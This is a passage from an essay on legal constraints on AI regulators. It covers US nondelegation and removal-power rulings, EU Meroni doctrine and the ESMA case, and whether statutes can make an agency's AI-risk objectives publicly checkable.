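American courts require much less of a legislature than Tucker does. Congress may give an agency discretion only if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The U.S. Supreme Court majority explained in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that the statute must usually make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority, and must let courts and the public tell whether the agency has followed the law. Congress must give more guidance to an agency whose actions affect the whole economy than to one with a narrow technical task.

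The case concerned a fund that subsidises communications services for rural areas, poor households, schools and others. Telecoms companies pay a share of their relevant revenue into it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets that share, which was 25.2 per cent in early 2022. An advocacy group, Consumers' Research, argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit. The Court held, by 6 votes to 3, that Congress could instead tell the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, because the law also described who should benefit and which services qualified.

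The majority pointed out that a numerical limit may not restrain an agency. Congress could, for example, let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, far more than the programme costs. Similarly, an AI law that capped annual risk at 1 in 10 would be precise but would rule out very little.

The ruling also matters for the private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act. A private body may make recommendations to an agency if they take effect only with the agency's approval. The bill's verifiers mostly make recommendations, so they would probably meet this test. Companies could more easily challenge a rule that made a verifier's corrections binding without any government decision.

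In a concurring opinion, Justice Kavanaugh noted that courts presume Congress hasn't authorised agencies to make major domestic rules unless it clearly says so. The Court has not applied this presumption to national security, but a law meant to let an agency suspend widely used models would be legally safer if it expressly granted that power, as the FRONTIER Act does.

Tucker's independent agencies need policymakers with secure jobs, and most American regulators can no longer offer that security. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them, and the Court counted all three as executive power. The same would almost certainly apply to an AI regulator that could suspend models.

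The Court did not decide what happens to bodies without executive power, and it mentioned powers that are only investigative and informative. Congress might therefore still be able to protect members of a board that only investigates AI incidents. The Court also left the Federal Reserve's position open.

On the same day, 29 June, the Court refused by 5 votes to 4 to let President Trump remove Fed governor Lisa Cook while her case continued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls this a narrow ruling based on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* adds that the majority didn't fully define what would justify a dismissal.

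Chief Justice Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that insulating an agency from the president often just makes it more dependent on Congress. Tucker sees the same danger, so he wants independent agencies to have secure budgets as well. He had also wanted courts to demand clearer objectives from such agencies. In 2025 Kavanaugh suggested either something similar or letting the president dismiss the agencies' heads, and the Court chose the second option.

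An American AI regulator's lasting commitments now have to come mainly from the wording of the statute, because a president can replace the regulator's head overnight but can't lawfully change a risk level that Congress has enacted. Precise statutory objectives are therefore more valuable than they were when officials had secure jobs.

### What EU law requires

The EU's limit on delegation goes back to *Meroni*, a 1958 case about two private bodies that ran a levy and subsidy scheme for scrap metal. The judges ruled that the European Coal and Steel Community could give such bodies only clearly defined executive powers that a court could review.

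In 2012 Britain used this doctrine to challenge the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) upheld the power because conditions and criteria limited the agency's discretion.

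ESMA's power would be a useful model for a law on suspending AI systems. The agency can act against a threat to financial markets or stability that national authorities have not adequately addressed, but it can take only two kinds of measure. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, ESMA must consider how far a measure would address the threat and whether it would harm market efficiency. The agency therefore still weighs stability against efficiency, and the Court did not require the law to specify how much weight to give each.

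Britain also relied on an older case, *Romano*, to argue that agencies may not make quasi-legislative rules. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) explains that the Court rejected this argument, partly because the EU treaty expressly permits agencies to adopt acts of general application. A future AI agency could therefore adopt some rules that apply to all developers.

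The present AI Office is part of the Commission, which holds the powers itself, so *Meroni* is not an obstacle for it. *Meroni* would matter if the EU created a separate AI agency. A general power to restrict models where "necessary and appropriate" could then amount to a "very large measure of discretion". WLR Daily's *United Kingdom v European Parliament and another* (2014) quotes that phrase to describe what the treaty forbids.

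### Why a lawful mandate can fail Tucker's test

American and EU judges ask whether they can tell when an agency has exceeded its powers. Tucker also wants the public to be able to tell how well the agency is using them. Suppose a law told an AI regulator to protect the public from catastrophic harm while supporting innovation, and let it restrict models with dangerous faults for up to 90 days. A court could strike down a suspension that lasted 120 days or applied to a model without a fault. But if a model did have a dangerous fault, the regulator could lawfully leave it running, block the questions or suspend it, as long as it gave sensible reasons, and nobody could show that it had failed to meet its objective.

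A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation uses "ascertainability" for the requirement that courts and the public be able to tell whether an agency has followed the law. This differs from monitorability, because a regulator can follow a vague law perfectly while the risk of catastrophe rises.

The telecoms law that the Supreme Court upheld in 2025 lets the FCC add principles to protect "the public interest, convenience, and necessity". Tucker uses almost the same words from the FCC's mandate as an example of vagueness, but the Court accepted the provision because any added principle must be consistent with the rest of the statute. Tucker doubts that judges alone could impose a stricter standard without damaging the Court's legitimacy. He thinks legislators would have to adopt it as a political norm before any court required it.
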